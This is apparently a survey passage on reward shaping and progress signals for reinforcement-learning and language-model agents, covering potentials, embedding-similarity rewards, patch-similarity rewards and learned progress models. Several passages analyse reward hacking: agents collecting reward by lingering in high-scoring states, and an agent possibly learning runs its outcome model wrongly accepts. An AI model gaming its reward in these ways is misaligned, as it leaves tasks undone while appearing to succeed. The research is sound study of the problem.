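Setting λ = 1 gives the original task, while at λ = 0 the agent considers only its next step and relies on the heuristic h for everything after it. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the discount factor falls to 0.495, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its size, compared with about nine tenths at λ = 1. Training starts with a low λ and raises it, so the agent gradually relies less on the heuristic. Cheng and colleagues used this method to speed up several learning algorithms on simulated robots and computer games.

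The guarantee no longer holds while λ is below 1, because the agent is partly maximising h. The paper illustrates this with a row of ten positions in which the best policy always moves right. It compares two heuristics: the value function of an agent that moves at random and that of a short-sighted agent. A heuristic mainly needs to put the states in the right order. The random agent's values made the better heuristic because they rise and fall along the row as V\* does, even though that agent earns less from the starting position. Training with those values found the best policy at λ = 0.5 and below. With the short-sighted agent's values, training failed at 0.5, and only raising λ towards 1 guaranteed success.

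For heuristics learned from logged data, Cheng and colleagues recommend pessimism and prove that existing pessimistic methods produce good ones. Such methods mark down the value of whatever the log hardly covers. Low estimates are safer because they can act as a floor. Suppose that in every state some action satisfies

h(s) ≤ E[r + γh(s′)]

An agent that always takes such an action earns at least h(s) on average, which follows from applying the same inequality to h(s′) and to each later state. This argument fails if h overestimates what the agent can still earn. For example, if h gives the closed order 0.5, the agent has no action left that could earn it.

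At λ = 0, an agent with h = 0.5 for the closed order and 0.4 for the order with the new address would change the speaker first every time. A cautious estimate might give the closed order a value of 0 because nobody in the log completed such an order. The agent would then choose correctly, even though 0.4 is far too low for the other order. But caution also makes a good route that rarely appears in the log look worse than it is until λ rises.

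This is consistent with Wiewiora's point that high starting values help, because a Q-learning agent that visits an overrated state lowers its estimate and in time goes elsewhere. In heuristic-guided training, however, h stays fixed, so the agent collects the same inflated reward on every visit for as long as λ is low.

### Potentials from language and vision-language models

Because any function can serve as Φ, a developer can use a model's guess of the agent's progress without fully trusting it. A wrong guess may slow training, but it can't make a wrong policy optimal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that reward code written freely by a language model has no such guarantee.

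Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested this on simulated robot arms. They showed a small vision-language model two camera images and a sentence describing the goal, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They trained a scoring model on the answers, mapped its output to between 0 and 0.9, and used the result as the potential, which they set to zero at the end of each episode. The upper limit keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. For comparison, they took a model trained in much the same way and added its output directly to the outcome reward.

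| Task | Correct comparisons | Used as potential | Used directly as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Faster than outcome reward alone | About as good |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Faster | Hindered learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Faster | Hindered learning |
| Press button | 59.4% | Faster | Hindered learning |
| Open window | 54.7% | Faster | About as good |
| Open door | 48.5% | Slightly faster | Worse than outcome reward alone |
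| Open drawer | 47.7% | Slightly faster | Worse than outcome reward alone |

The model did no better than guessing on the last two tasks, since always choosing the same image would score 49.5 percent. On the window, door, drawer and button tasks, it chose the second image at least 80 percent of the time, regardless of which image came second. Direct rewards hindered learning even on the top burner, where the model got 70 percent of the comparisons right. On the button task, the agent with the learned potential also beat one with a hand-designed reward based on information the agent doesn't normally have.

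In another door test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with correct answers and flipped a set share of them. Clear gains over the outcome reward began at 60 percent correct answers. With more than half of the answers wrong, agents tended to start off worse than those trained with only the outcome reward but overtook them later, even when every answer was wrong. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the misleading potential may still have made the agents explore more. That is encouraging for robot arms that can retry thousands of times, but an agent on a live website can't explore so freely.

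A language model can also write the potential as a program. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o divide robot tasks into subtasks and write Python code that computes progress from the positions of the robot and the objects. Their reward was the discounted change in progress plus a bonus for success. On two hard tasks, pulling an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, their agents succeeded nearly every time, while the other methods succeeded less than 15 percent of the time. When they rewarded the progress score itself instead of its change, the success rate rose at first and then fell, while the reward per episode kept climbing. As with the bicycle, an agent can collect a lot of this reward without finishing the task, by staying in a state that scores well.

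Both projects score states. Asking a model whether the agent's last action was good is riskier, because the score then also depends on the action. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found an error of this kind in an earlier method that learns a changing potential Φ(s, a) from any advice about actions. The method's shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions in the same state and so can change which action looks best. Correcting for this term restored the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but the method no longer sped up learning. They propose a simpler method that biases the agent's choices towards the advice at the start of training and gradually reduces the bias to zero.

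Subgoals create a similar gap. Hounwanou and colleagues have a language model score how close the agent is to its current subgoal g, and use the score as a potential Φ(s, g). Their shaping reward, γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), uses the old subgoal in both terms, even when the subgoal has changed by s′. Suppose γ = 1 and the agent picks up a key, raising the score from 0 to 1. The next subgoal is to open the door, and its score starts at 0. The agent keeps the reward of 1 for the key because the drop from 1 to 0 is never subtracted, so the shaping rewards no longer cancel. Using the new subgoal in the first term would fix this. Their proof of policy invariance doesn't account for the change of subgoal, and their small training experiment couldn't reveal the problem because they turned shaping off to save computing time.

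### Shaping for language-model agents

Researchers working on language-model agents often use potentials without keeping the guarantee of policy invariance. *HarnessMDP* (2026), on training the controller of the software around a language model, proves policy invariance for tasks with a fixed number of steps, but its experiments set every potential to zero. The guarantee doesn't require true potentials, although *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues that exact shaping is rarely practical when they are unknown. Developers lose the guarantee when they change the form of the reward, for example by rescaling each difference in potential separately.

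Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) make such a change deliberately in *PGPO*. Their method needs no separate model to estimate progress. The agent attempts the same task several times, and an observation's potential is the average later reward over all visits to it, across all attempts. A step therefore gets credit for leading to an observation from which other attempts often succeeded, even if its own attempt failed. On the last step, the actual outcome replaces the next potential. The method then standardises the changes in potential across all steps taken from the same observation and adds them to an existing step-by-step training signal, with more weight on tasks that the agent usually fails. Zheng and colleagues state that the method lacks the policy invariance of true shaping. They report strong overall results on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, with almost no extra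 computation.

When every attempt fails, every average is zero, so the new signal disappears when its weight is greatest. The signal can also indicate progress that the agent hasn't made. In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Zheng and colleagues treat two visits as the same if their current observations have identical text, and the text on arriving at the closed cabinet doesn't mention the mug's temperature. An agent that arrives with a cold mug therefore gets the same potential as one that has already heated it.

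## Similarity between the current state and the goal

Signals that measure how similar the current state is to the goal depend entirely on the descriptions they compare, so a description that leaves out the mug's temperature is a problem for them too.

If u is the embedding of the current state, or of a recording of the agent's recent behaviour, and v is the embedding of the goal or instruction, their cosine similarity is

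cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of u. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The simplest embedding counts words. With one entry each for "take", "the", "red", "blue" and "pill", the instruction "take the red pill" becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) and "take the blue pill" becomes (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). The products add up to 3, and |u| and |v| are both 2, so the cosine is 3/4. The table applies the same calculation to four attempts.

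| Instruction | What the agent did | Cosine of word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Take the red pill | Swallow the crimson tablet | 0.25 |
| Take the red pill | Take the blue pill | 0.75 |
| Pick up a tool, then fix a machine | Pick up a tool | 0.79 |
| Turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance | Perform maintenance, then turn off the machinery | 1 |

Only the first agent followed its instruction, and it has the lowest score. Learned embedding models do much better in that row because their training puts "crimson tablet" close to "red pill". The other three rows are harder for them. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, use these three cases to illustrate two faults of cosine similarity. One is *state entanglement*, matching the words of an instruction while missing the resulting state, as with the two pills. The other is *composition insensitivity*, ignoring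 missing or reordered parts, as with the tool and the machinery.

### Recordings that no longer match

Huang and colleagues used three games to look for both faults in CLIP, a 2021 model that embeds images and text in the same space. In Minigrid, the agent has to find several objects in a grid of rooms and touch them in the right order. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari adventure game with ladders, keys and rolling skulls. Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers food, fights monsters and makes tools.

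They fine-tuned CLIP on recordings of expert play paired with matching instructions. Then they altered either the recording or the instruction in a pair so that the play no longer fulfilled the instruction.

| Alteration | Recording | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | Frames in reverse order | Unchanged |
| Negated | Unchanged | "Do not" added |
| Swapped | Second task, then first | First task, then second |
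| Truncated | First task only | First task, then second |

The fine-tuned models gave the altered pairs high scores in all three games, even though their fine-tuning had included similar altered pairs as examples of mismatches. Newer embedding models may do better on these tests, so the results demonstrate the fault but don't measure how common it is today.

### Worse than no signal

Huang and colleagues tested how such scores affect a learning agent. They gave the agent a list of expert instructions and, at every step, added the similarity between its behaviour and the current instruction to its reward. They tried two designs adapted from earlier work: Pixl2R, which compares the instruction with the current frame, and ELLM-, which compares it with the changes over a stretch of play.

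Both designs move on to the next instruction once the agent has collected a total reward of 2 for the current one. At a similarity of 0.5 per step, that takes four steps, whether or not the agent has carried out the instruction. Because the reward is the similarity itself rather than the change in similarity, the agent can collect reward up to that limit by staying in a place that scores well.

For comparison, other agents received an exploration reward for observations they hadn't seen before, which doesn't use instructions. The score combines success rates on the subtasks with a geometric mean, which limits how much a few easy subtasks can raise it. In Minigrid, agents with the exploration reward scored 55.5, while agents with the two similarity rewards scored 12.4 and 19.4. Agents with neither reward scored 24.9, so in this game the similarity rewards were worse than no intermediate feedback.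 Combining the similarity rewards with the exploration reward raised their scores only to 17.3 and 30.9.

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received similarity rewards across large parts of the map, including for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, the reward model also often failed to detect when the agent had reached its goal. Minigrid's images show abstract coloured shapes, unlike the photographs CLIP was trained on.

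A good test result on recorded data didn't prevent the problem. In Crafter, about 98 percent of the pairs that the fine-tuned models accepted in a held-out test were correct matches, yet agents trained with these models scored 9.4 and 10.8, against 16.8 for agents trained without them. The test data came from expert play, whereas a learning agent meets many situations that experts avoid. The lower scores can't be attributed to the models' errors alone, though, because the fixed instructions also hindered the agents. They led towards mining a diamond and didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacked.

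### Missing rewards and false ones

The learned reward models made both kinds of error, so Huang and colleagues separated them with an artificial reward that read the agent's true position from the game. One version rewarded the agent for reaching all but a set percentage of the subgoals in the instructions. The other rewarded every subgoal and also gave a small one-off reward of 0.1 in a set percentage of other places on the map. The false rewards lowered the agents' final scores more than the missing ones did.

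The two errors were not matched in total size. A map has many more places than an instruction list has subgoals, so part of the difference may come from the number of false rewards. There is still good reason to expect false rewards to do more harm. If a reward is missing, the agent can still explore or learn from the outcome reward, but a false reward gives it a reason to go somewhere useless. A false positive also overestimates what the agent can still earn, which is the kind of error that pessimistic heuristics avoid.

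Three members of the same team had run a more detailed version of this experiment a year earlier, in *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023). They used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and an agent that already had an exploration reward. They added rewards for following instructions collected from game forums, and loosened the conditions for earning them step by step. The last column of the table shows the area under the learning curve, which is higher when the agent learns faster.

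| Added reward | Training runs that reached the goal | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Full matches in the right order | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also half rewards for partial matches | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Partial matches allowed, in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |
| Learned language reward | 16.7% | 0.069 |

The learned reward in the last row came from a classifier trained on 5,000 annotated clips rather than from cosine similarity. It did about as badly as the artificial reward that ignored order. Agents given that artificial reward kept trying to follow the final instruction, "walk left to the door", without first fetching the key that opens it. A complete run still earned the most reward, so the agents could in theory have learned the right behaviour, but most never reached the goal, even with the exploration reward.

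Without an exploration reward, the agent never reached the goal on its own, but it did in every run once it was rewarded for fully matching the instructions in the right order. It still learned more slowly than the agent with only the exploration reward, which had found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope instead of going down a ladder and along a conveyor belt, as the instructions described. Rewarding an agent for resembling one expert's route can therefore slow its learning even when every match is correct.

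Gaps in the instructions did less harm than loose matching. When Huang and colleagues left out intermediate steps, learning did not slow significantly. Leaving out one kind of information entirely, such as which actions to take, made training longer and less predictable. Rewarding partial matches can still help. In the easiest of the three rooms, agents with instruction rewards learned faster than agents with the exploration reward alone, although false positives slowed them down.

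### Paying once for a confident match

The 2024 paper also proposes a fix called BiMI, which changes the reward in two ways. First, the agent gets no reward until the similarity passes a high threshold q. It then gets a single reward, and the program moves on to the next instruction. Huang and colleagues chose q using pairs known to match, aiming for at least 90 percent of correct matches to pass.

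The other change is a penalty for instructions that the model seems to recognise everywhere. Let p be the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the similarity to this instruction was above q. The reward for passing the threshold is then

r = max(1 − p, 0)

and the reward is 0 otherwise. If the model detects "climb the ladder" at 5 percent of all steps, a match earns 0.95. If it detects the instruction at 60 percent of all steps, most of those detections are probably wrong, and a match earns only 0.4.

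The table gives the results for Pixl2R, the design that looks at a single frame.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| One-time reward above threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| One-time reward with frequency penalty | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| The same, plus exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

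In Minigrid, the two changes tripled the score of the similarity reward. Adding exploration raised the score to 57.7, but exploration alone scored 55.5, so the revised similarity reward contributed little. It contributed more in Montezuma's Revenge, where the combination scored 0.267 and exploration alone scored 0.174. These agents still couldn't finish the game, but they trained on 8 million frames, and mastering it takes about a billion.

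The repair failed in Crafter. The frequency penalty lowers the reward for instructions that often seem fulfilled, on the assumption that these are probably false alarms. But an agent in Crafter has to repeat some tasks, such as drinking water. The penalty reduced the reward for these too, and the score fell from 10.7 to 8.0. Even with the exploration reward, the agent scored 11.0, well below the 16.8 it would have reached with no extra reward.

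BiMI makes a doubtful score less harmful, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. The model still compares one embedding of everything on the screen with one embedding of the whole instruction.

### Comparing one object at a time

A single embedding of a long description has to represent everything in it. If one mug moves in a room with thirty objects, the embedding may hardly change, even if moving that mug is the whole task. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this "score dilution" and propose StateFactory, a method that compares smaller pieces of the description.

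At every step, a language model reads the latest observation and updates a list of the relevant objects. Each object has a name and a set of attributes, such as a location or a temperature. The language model writes a similar list for the goal. StateFactory then looks for the best counterpart of each goal object k among the current objects i:

match(k) = max over i of [sim(name of k, name of i) × average of sim(required value, current value)]

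The average is taken over all attributes the goal requires, and "sim" is the similarity between the embeddings of two short texts. The progress signal is the mean of match(k) over all goal objects.

Suppose the task is to put a hot potato on the dining table, and the agent is holding a potato it has just heated. The name matches (1), the temperature matches (1) and the location doesn't (say 0.2), so the match is 1 × (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. A hot apple already on the table has the right temperature and location, but if "apple" and "potato" have a similarity of 0.5, its match is 0.5 × (1 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so the program picks the potato. If the program didn't multiply by the similarity of the names, the apple would score 1.

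The list of goals can change during the task, but only in limited ways. For example, when the agent first sees a suitable CD, "a CD" in the goal becomes "cd 1". Under its instructions, the language model may not add steps it has worked out itself, including prerequisites and obstacles the agent has to remove. This prevents it from inventing goals, but necessary preparation may then not count as progress. In the Sussman anomaly, the goal list would contain A on B and B on C, with no entry for moving C off A.

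### How closely the signal follows expert runs

Shen and colleagues built a benchmark called RewardPrediction to measure how accurate such signals are. It contains 2,454 runs from five text environments: household tasks in ALFWorld, science experiments in ScienceWorld, online shopping in WebShop, adventure games in TextWorld and block-stacking in BlocksWorld. Half of the runs come from experts and half from agents acting at random. A method has to estimate the agent's progress after every step.

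The error measure is the EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, in a simplified form:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Here ρ is the correlation between estimated and true progress. D is 0 if the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, D doesn't show whether an estimate of 0.5 means the job is half done.

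The researchers then compared four ways of describing the state, from raw text to separate attributes.

| Description of the state | Error, all environments | Error, BlocksWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Relevant facts as a list of sentences | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Facts grouped by object | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Objects with separate attributes | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Each step lowered the error. Removing irrelevant text brought the largest gain, and separating attributes helped because an object's colour no longer obscured a change in its location. Together, the steps raised the correlation from about 0.35 to about 0.82.

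The BlocksWorld column starts much worse, with an error of 0.88. That corresponds to a correlation of about −0.55, so similarity between the raw text and the goal tended to fall as the expert got closer to finishing. A likely reason is that the expert often has to take a wrong pile apart before building the right one.

Better descriptions removed much of that error, but not all. Shen and colleagues also ran StateFactory with the true final state of each expert run as its goal, and the BlocksWorld error only fell from 0.43 to 0.40. Misreading the goal therefore explains little of the remaining error. Some of it probably comes from measuring resemblance in a task where a state's resemblance to the goal doesn't reliably track the number of steps left.

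A language model judge that read the whole history and gave its own progress score had an error of 0.363 in BlocksWorld, against 0.427 for StateFactory with the same underlying model. The judge also had a lower error in TextWorld (0.115 against 0.201), but StateFactory was more accurate in the other three environments and overall (0.297 against 0.322). The judge may have done better in BlocksWorld because, unlike a similarity score, it can take into account what still has to happen.

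StateFactory also depends on the embedding model that compares the short texts. Shen and colleagues tested several of these models by checking whether each one placed a statement closer to a paraphrase than to a statement with a different meaning. In one case, the statement was "The tissuebox 1 is examined", the paraphrase described holding the tissue box under the lamp, and the third sentence placed the box on a side table. The weakest model placed the statement closer to the side-table sentence, apparently because both were about the same object. It was right in 67 percent of all cases, and StateFactory's error with it was 0.45. The model that the researchers adopted was right in 81 percent, so even separate attributes don't fully prevent state entanglement.

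Developers can instead train a model on examples of progress, but such models did not transfer well, and their error rose by an average of 138 percent in environments they had not been trained on. One model trained on WebShop had an error of 0.242 there and about 0.71 in ALFWorld, BlocksWorld and TextWorld, which is no better than an unrelated signal. A model trained on all five environments had an error of 0.282, slightly better than StateFactory. Training is therefore reasonable when a developer has examples from the tasks the agent will face.

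All these errors are measured against a simple definition of true progress. After step t of an expert run of T steps, true progress is t/T. In a random run, it is mostly zero. The share of an expert run that has passed can differ from how close the agent is to the goal. In one WebShop run, a shopper opens the page of a suitable pasta, reads the description and returns to the page. True progress is 0.4 on the first visit and 0.8 on the second, although buying the pasta takes one click both times. The benchmark also contains few plausible mistakes, since experts avoid them and random agents mostly wander. A low error therefore shows that a signal can distinguish purposeful work from aimless activity, but not that it can detect a plausible mistake.

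Results from acting agents are more direct evidence. Shen and colleagues extended ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between written reasoning and actions. In their version, the agent shortlists three to five candidate actions. StateFactory estimates how much each would raise the state's similarity to the goal, subtracts a penalty for repetition, and passes the scores to the language model, which then chooses an action.

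| Environment | Success with ReAct | Success with ReAct and StateFactory |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 34.3% | 56.0% |
| BlocksWorld | 85.0% | 93.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 22.6% | 35.0% |

These are large gains, and BlocksWorld improved even though the signal is least accurate there. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the similarity score and how much from the shortlist and the repetition penalty, either of which could help an agent that keeps returning to the same states. The language model made the final choice, so it could ignore a misleading score.

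### Similarity to a reference patch

Sometimes a developer can compare the agent's work with an example of the right answer. Software repair is the best-known case, because public repositories contain millions of problems together with the changes that fixed them. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model this way. The model read a bug report and the relevant files, then wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code). The reward was −1 if the patch had the wrong format. Otherwise, it was the textual similarity, between 0 and 1, of the model's patch to the one the project's developers had accepted.

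A standard Python function computes this reward without embeddings. It finds the stretches of text that two patches share and returns 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total length of both texts. Suppose the accepted patch contains the first line below.

| Line of code | Correct? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `if count >= limit:` | Yes (accepted patch) | 1 |
| `if count > limit:` | No, it misses the case where the two are equal | 0.97 |
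| `if not count < limit:` | Yes, for ordinary numbers | 0.82 |

The wrong line scores higher than the correct alternative. One small difference in the text can decide the result, as with the pills, and the reference is only one of several good solutions, as with the shortcut in Montezuma's Revenge.

Wei and colleagues had practical reasons for accepting this. Running a project's tests takes a lot of computation, and many repositories have no environment in which the code will run. The researchers also used GRPO, which can learn from a group of 16 failed attempts only if their scores differ. The reward stayed near zero when they rewarded only exact copies of the accepted patch, and the graded score worked better.

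The trained model solved 41.0 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, which was the best result reported at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Training did not involve running code, but to reach this score the system wrote 500 patches per issue and ran tests to help choose one. The model also improved on tasks outside its training, including mathematics.

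Later work found better rewards that also avoid running tests. *Satori-SWE* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared text similarity with a classifier trained to label patches as correct or incorrect. Training on text similarity reduced the model's syntax errors but did not improve its reasoning about the bug, and the classifier gave better results. In a similar comparison, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used another language model to judge whether a patch was equivalent in meaning to the accepted one, and these judgements also made a better reward than text similarity. The same experiments indicate that text similarity is unreliable below about 0.5, because a patch that shares less than half of its text with the accepted one may be either a different solution to the same problem or nonsense.

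The practical case against running tests has also weakened. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes two systems trained on the results of running code. DeepSWE received a reward only for verified completion of the task and achieved leading results among open models. Qwen3-Coder trained in 20,000 parallel environments. These systems show that large-scale training on executed code is feasible, but they differ from SWE-RL in much more than their reward, so their scores don't measure how much running tests helps.

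Tests are also limited because they usually give only a pass or a fail. *SWE-RM* (2025) used a learned reward model that scores an agent's work without running it and gives finer gradations than a test. Feedback from this model raised the share of solved SWE-bench Verified problems by 3 percentage points over training on test results.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of rewards for programming models, recommends keeping test results as the main reward and using similarity to a reference only as a supplement, because overlapping text is not evidence that code works. Similarity remains the usual reward for tasks such as describing code in words, where the output can't be run.

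Similarity can change what the model learns even when it is only added to the reward for passing the tests. Suppose a patch earns 1 for passing, plus half its similarity to the reference, which ranges from 0 to 1. A failing patch can never earn more than a passing one. But a style of patch that passes half the time with a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.95 on average, while a style that passes 60 percent of the time with a similarity of 0.5 earns 0.85. Training would favour the first style, even though it works less often.

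## Estimates learned from the course of demonstrations

A reference patch contains only the final answer, but a recording of a successful run also contains the steps that led to it, in order. Developers can use that order to train a model that estimates progress. They label the situation after step t of a successful run of T steps with t/T, the measure that Shen and colleagues used to test similarity scores, and train the model to predict this elapsed-time label from the task and the agent's current situation. The reward for each step is the change in the model's prediction.

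In a run with no wasted steps, the steps to go are d = T − t, so

t/T = 1 − d/T

and the label tracks real progress exactly. Few runs are like that. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that many methods train on time order or timestamps, although real progress is often uneven.

### A ten-step run for a four-step form

Suppose an agent has to open an online form, enter a name, enter a date and submit the form. The site keeps whatever the agent has typed. In one run, the agent leaves the page and returns, deletes a correct entry and retypes it, and waits twice for no reason.

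| Step | Action | Elapsed-time label | Steps to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | Open the form | 0.1 | 3 |
| 2 | Enter the name | 0.2 | 2 |
| 3 | Leave the page | 0.3 | 3 |
| 4 | Open the form again | 0.4 | 2 |
| 5 | Delete the name | 0.5 | 3 |
| 6 | Enter the name again | 0.6 | 2 |
| 7 | Wait | 0.7 | 2 |
| 8 | Wait | 0.8 | 2 |
| 9 | Enter the date | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 | Submit | 1 | 0 |

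Deleting the name raises the label by 0.1, as much as entering the date. The form is in the same condition after steps 2 and 8, but the labels are 0.2 and 0.8. In a direct four-step run, the label for that condition would be 0.5. A model given only the current page has to predict roughly the average of these labels. A model that is also given the history can fit them better by counting steps, but it then rewards the agent for taking more steps.

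Stage labels reduce this problem by counting completed parts of the task. *Grana* (2026) describes a robot assembling a toy-like airplane in nine subtasks, the seventh of which is inserting a screw. During this subtask, the label is (6 + p)/9, where p is the progress within the subtask. In one recording, the first attempt fails after 8.3 seconds. By then p has reached 0.88, because it is scaled to the fastest run, which took 9 seconds to reach 0.95. The method then resets p, which lowers the label from 0.76 to 0.67 if p returns to zero. An elapsed-time label would keep rising through the 19 seconds before the robot starts to recover.

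### Failures that the recordings leave out

Successful demonstrations contain few mistakes, and labels based on elapsed time keep rising even through those. The model is therefore never trained to lower its score when a mistake sets the task back. Its training data also contains no runs that fail because one detail is wrong at the end, so it learns to give a score near 1 to anything that looks like an ending.

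In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained on demonstrations may predict rising progress while a robot is moving further from its goal, and so reward the action that caused the setback. Some developers repeat frames of a recording to imitate a stall, or reverse them to imitate a setback. But a reversed video of a robot placing a cup on a shelf shows the robot carrying the cup back down, not the cup lying where it fell. Adding failed runs with elapsed-time labels doesn't help either, because those labels rise even as the robot fails.

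Nie and colleagues instead mark events in real runs and train the model on comparisons. Nobody needs to know exactly how much progress a dropped cup costs, only that the score after the drop should be lower than before it and lower than after the robot has picked the cup up again. If a and r are the model's scores before the drop and after the recovery, each moment in between with score p adds this penalty to the training loss:

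max(0, p − min(a, r) + m)²

The penalty disappears once p is below both scores by the margin m. Ordinary successful runs still get elapsed-time labels, which fix the scale.

Using the predictions as potentials raised simulated robots' success rate across 40 tasks by 18 percentage points over the outcome reward alone. After 30 minutes of training on three real insertion tasks, robots succeeded 60.0 percent of the time, compared with 23.3 percent with the outcome reward alone. They reached 37.8 percent with *Robometer* (2026), a reward model that also learns from failed runs but compares whole runs. The timing of a loss therefore seems to matter, and comparing whole runs doesn't capture it.

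A model can also misjudge progress in a run that goes well. *ProgressCompass* (2026) gives an example with eight button presses, in which the frames look nearly identical and the model gives them all the same score. When the researchers told five progress models the current step of the task, the models' error fell by about four fifths.

### Key steps in a phone app

*PROGRM* (2025) trains progress models for agents that operate a phone app through its graphical interface. It measures progress by the steps that successful runs share instead of by elapsed time. A program groups similar successful runs of a task and extracts a "recipe" from each group, which is the longest sequence of actions that all the runs contain in the same order, even if other actions come in between. The program then compares each run, successful or not, with the recipe it matches best. A step that matches position k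 in a recipe of length L gets the label k/L, and the steps after it keep that label until the next match.

The recipe for the form would be to open it, enter the name, enter the date and submit. If the program matches the earliest occurrences, the label is 0.5 after step 2, stays there through the detours, and reaches 0.75 at step 9. The wasted steps don't raise the label, but deleting the name doesn't lower it, since these labels never fall.

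The rule can also produce a serious false positive, because it labels a step by its position in the recipe, not by the number of steps matched so far. In the shop with the strict rule, every successful run changes the address and then the speaker. If the recipe consists of these two changes, a failed run that changes only the speaker matches position 2 of 2 and gets a label of 1, although the order is closed.

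The researchers tested agents on 150 tasks in the WikiHow app. All agents started from the same imitation training. The outcome reward came from a model trained to judge whether a run had succeeded, so this reward could be wrong too.

| Source of reward | Tasks completed | Runs wrongly judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 56.0% | not applicable |
| Outcome model | 58.7% | 22.0% |
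| Progress model, labels from recipes | 59.3% | 7.3% |
| Progress model, labels from the app's milestones | 62.0% | 1.3% |

The recipe labels gained one task over the outcome model, 89 against 88. The milestone labels gained five, but they require an app that reports when the agent has reached an intermediate goal. The difference in false positives is much larger, but the models weren't compared on the same runs. The figures imply that each model evaluated the agent it had trained, so some of the 22 percent may come from an agent that had learned to produce runs its model wrongly accepted.

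Agents trained with either progress model got stuck less often in useless repetition, such as endless scrolling. Runs that almost completed the task but failed remained a problem. Some agents gave an article a thumbs-down when the instruction asked for a thumbs-up, and both the outcome model and the recipe-based model scored some of these runs highly.

In one successful run, the predicted progress fell when the agent went back a page and rose again when it recovered, even though the labels in the training data never decrease during a run. The page the agent returned to probably resembled pages with lower labels. A model's estimates can therefore reflect some setbacks that its labels don't, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

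### Credit that a later event can revoke

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification*, wrote rules for measuring progress in robot manipulation that allow progress to fall. They divide a run into subtasks, each a series of actions on one object, and weight each type of action by how long it usually takes. An action that succeeds earns its full weight. An attempt that engages the object but doesn't succeed earns half temporarily, and other actions earn nothing. When something undoes an earlier achievement, the program removes its credit. Progress at any moment is the credit currently held divided by a fixed budget, which is the credit left at the end of the subtask plus the weight of any actions still needed.

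Suppose a robot has to grasp a cube and place it on another, and each action has a weight of 1. The budget is 2.

| Event | Credit held | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper closes on the cube but doesn't secure it | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The cube slips out | 0 | 0 |
| The robot hesitates | 0 | 0 |
| The robot grasps the cube | 1 | 0.5 |
| The robot places the cube | 2 | 1 |

If the recording stopped after the successful grasp, placing the cube would count as a remaining action, so the final label would be 0.5. If the robot later knocked the cube down while working on another object, the program would remove the credit for placing it. These rules correct the main fault of elapsed-time labels, but they can still miss a dead end. Changing the speaker first, for example, doesn't undo any earlier progress, so the closed order would keep half its credit.

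In Xu and colleagues' labeling procedure, a vision-language model proposes the events, people correct their timing, and a program calculates the scores. They used it to build LOOM, a benchmark of 300 robot and human recordings with 19,618 human-calibrated frames, and to label more than 800 hours of training video for their model, NimCritic.

They also play each video backwards. A model that judges the situation should then give falling scores, but one that has learned to expect progress over time may keep raising them. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and labelled progress for videos played forwards and backwards, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The last column shows how accurately the model judged whether the task was complete.

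| Model | Forwards | Backwards | Completion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NimCritic | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| VLAC-CUT | 0.84 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Robometer 4B | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

VLAC-CUT, a specialised reward model, orders frames almost as well as NimCritic when the video plays forwards, but not when it plays backwards. GPT-6-Sol scored the frames in shuffled order, so its forward and backward results come from the same predictions.

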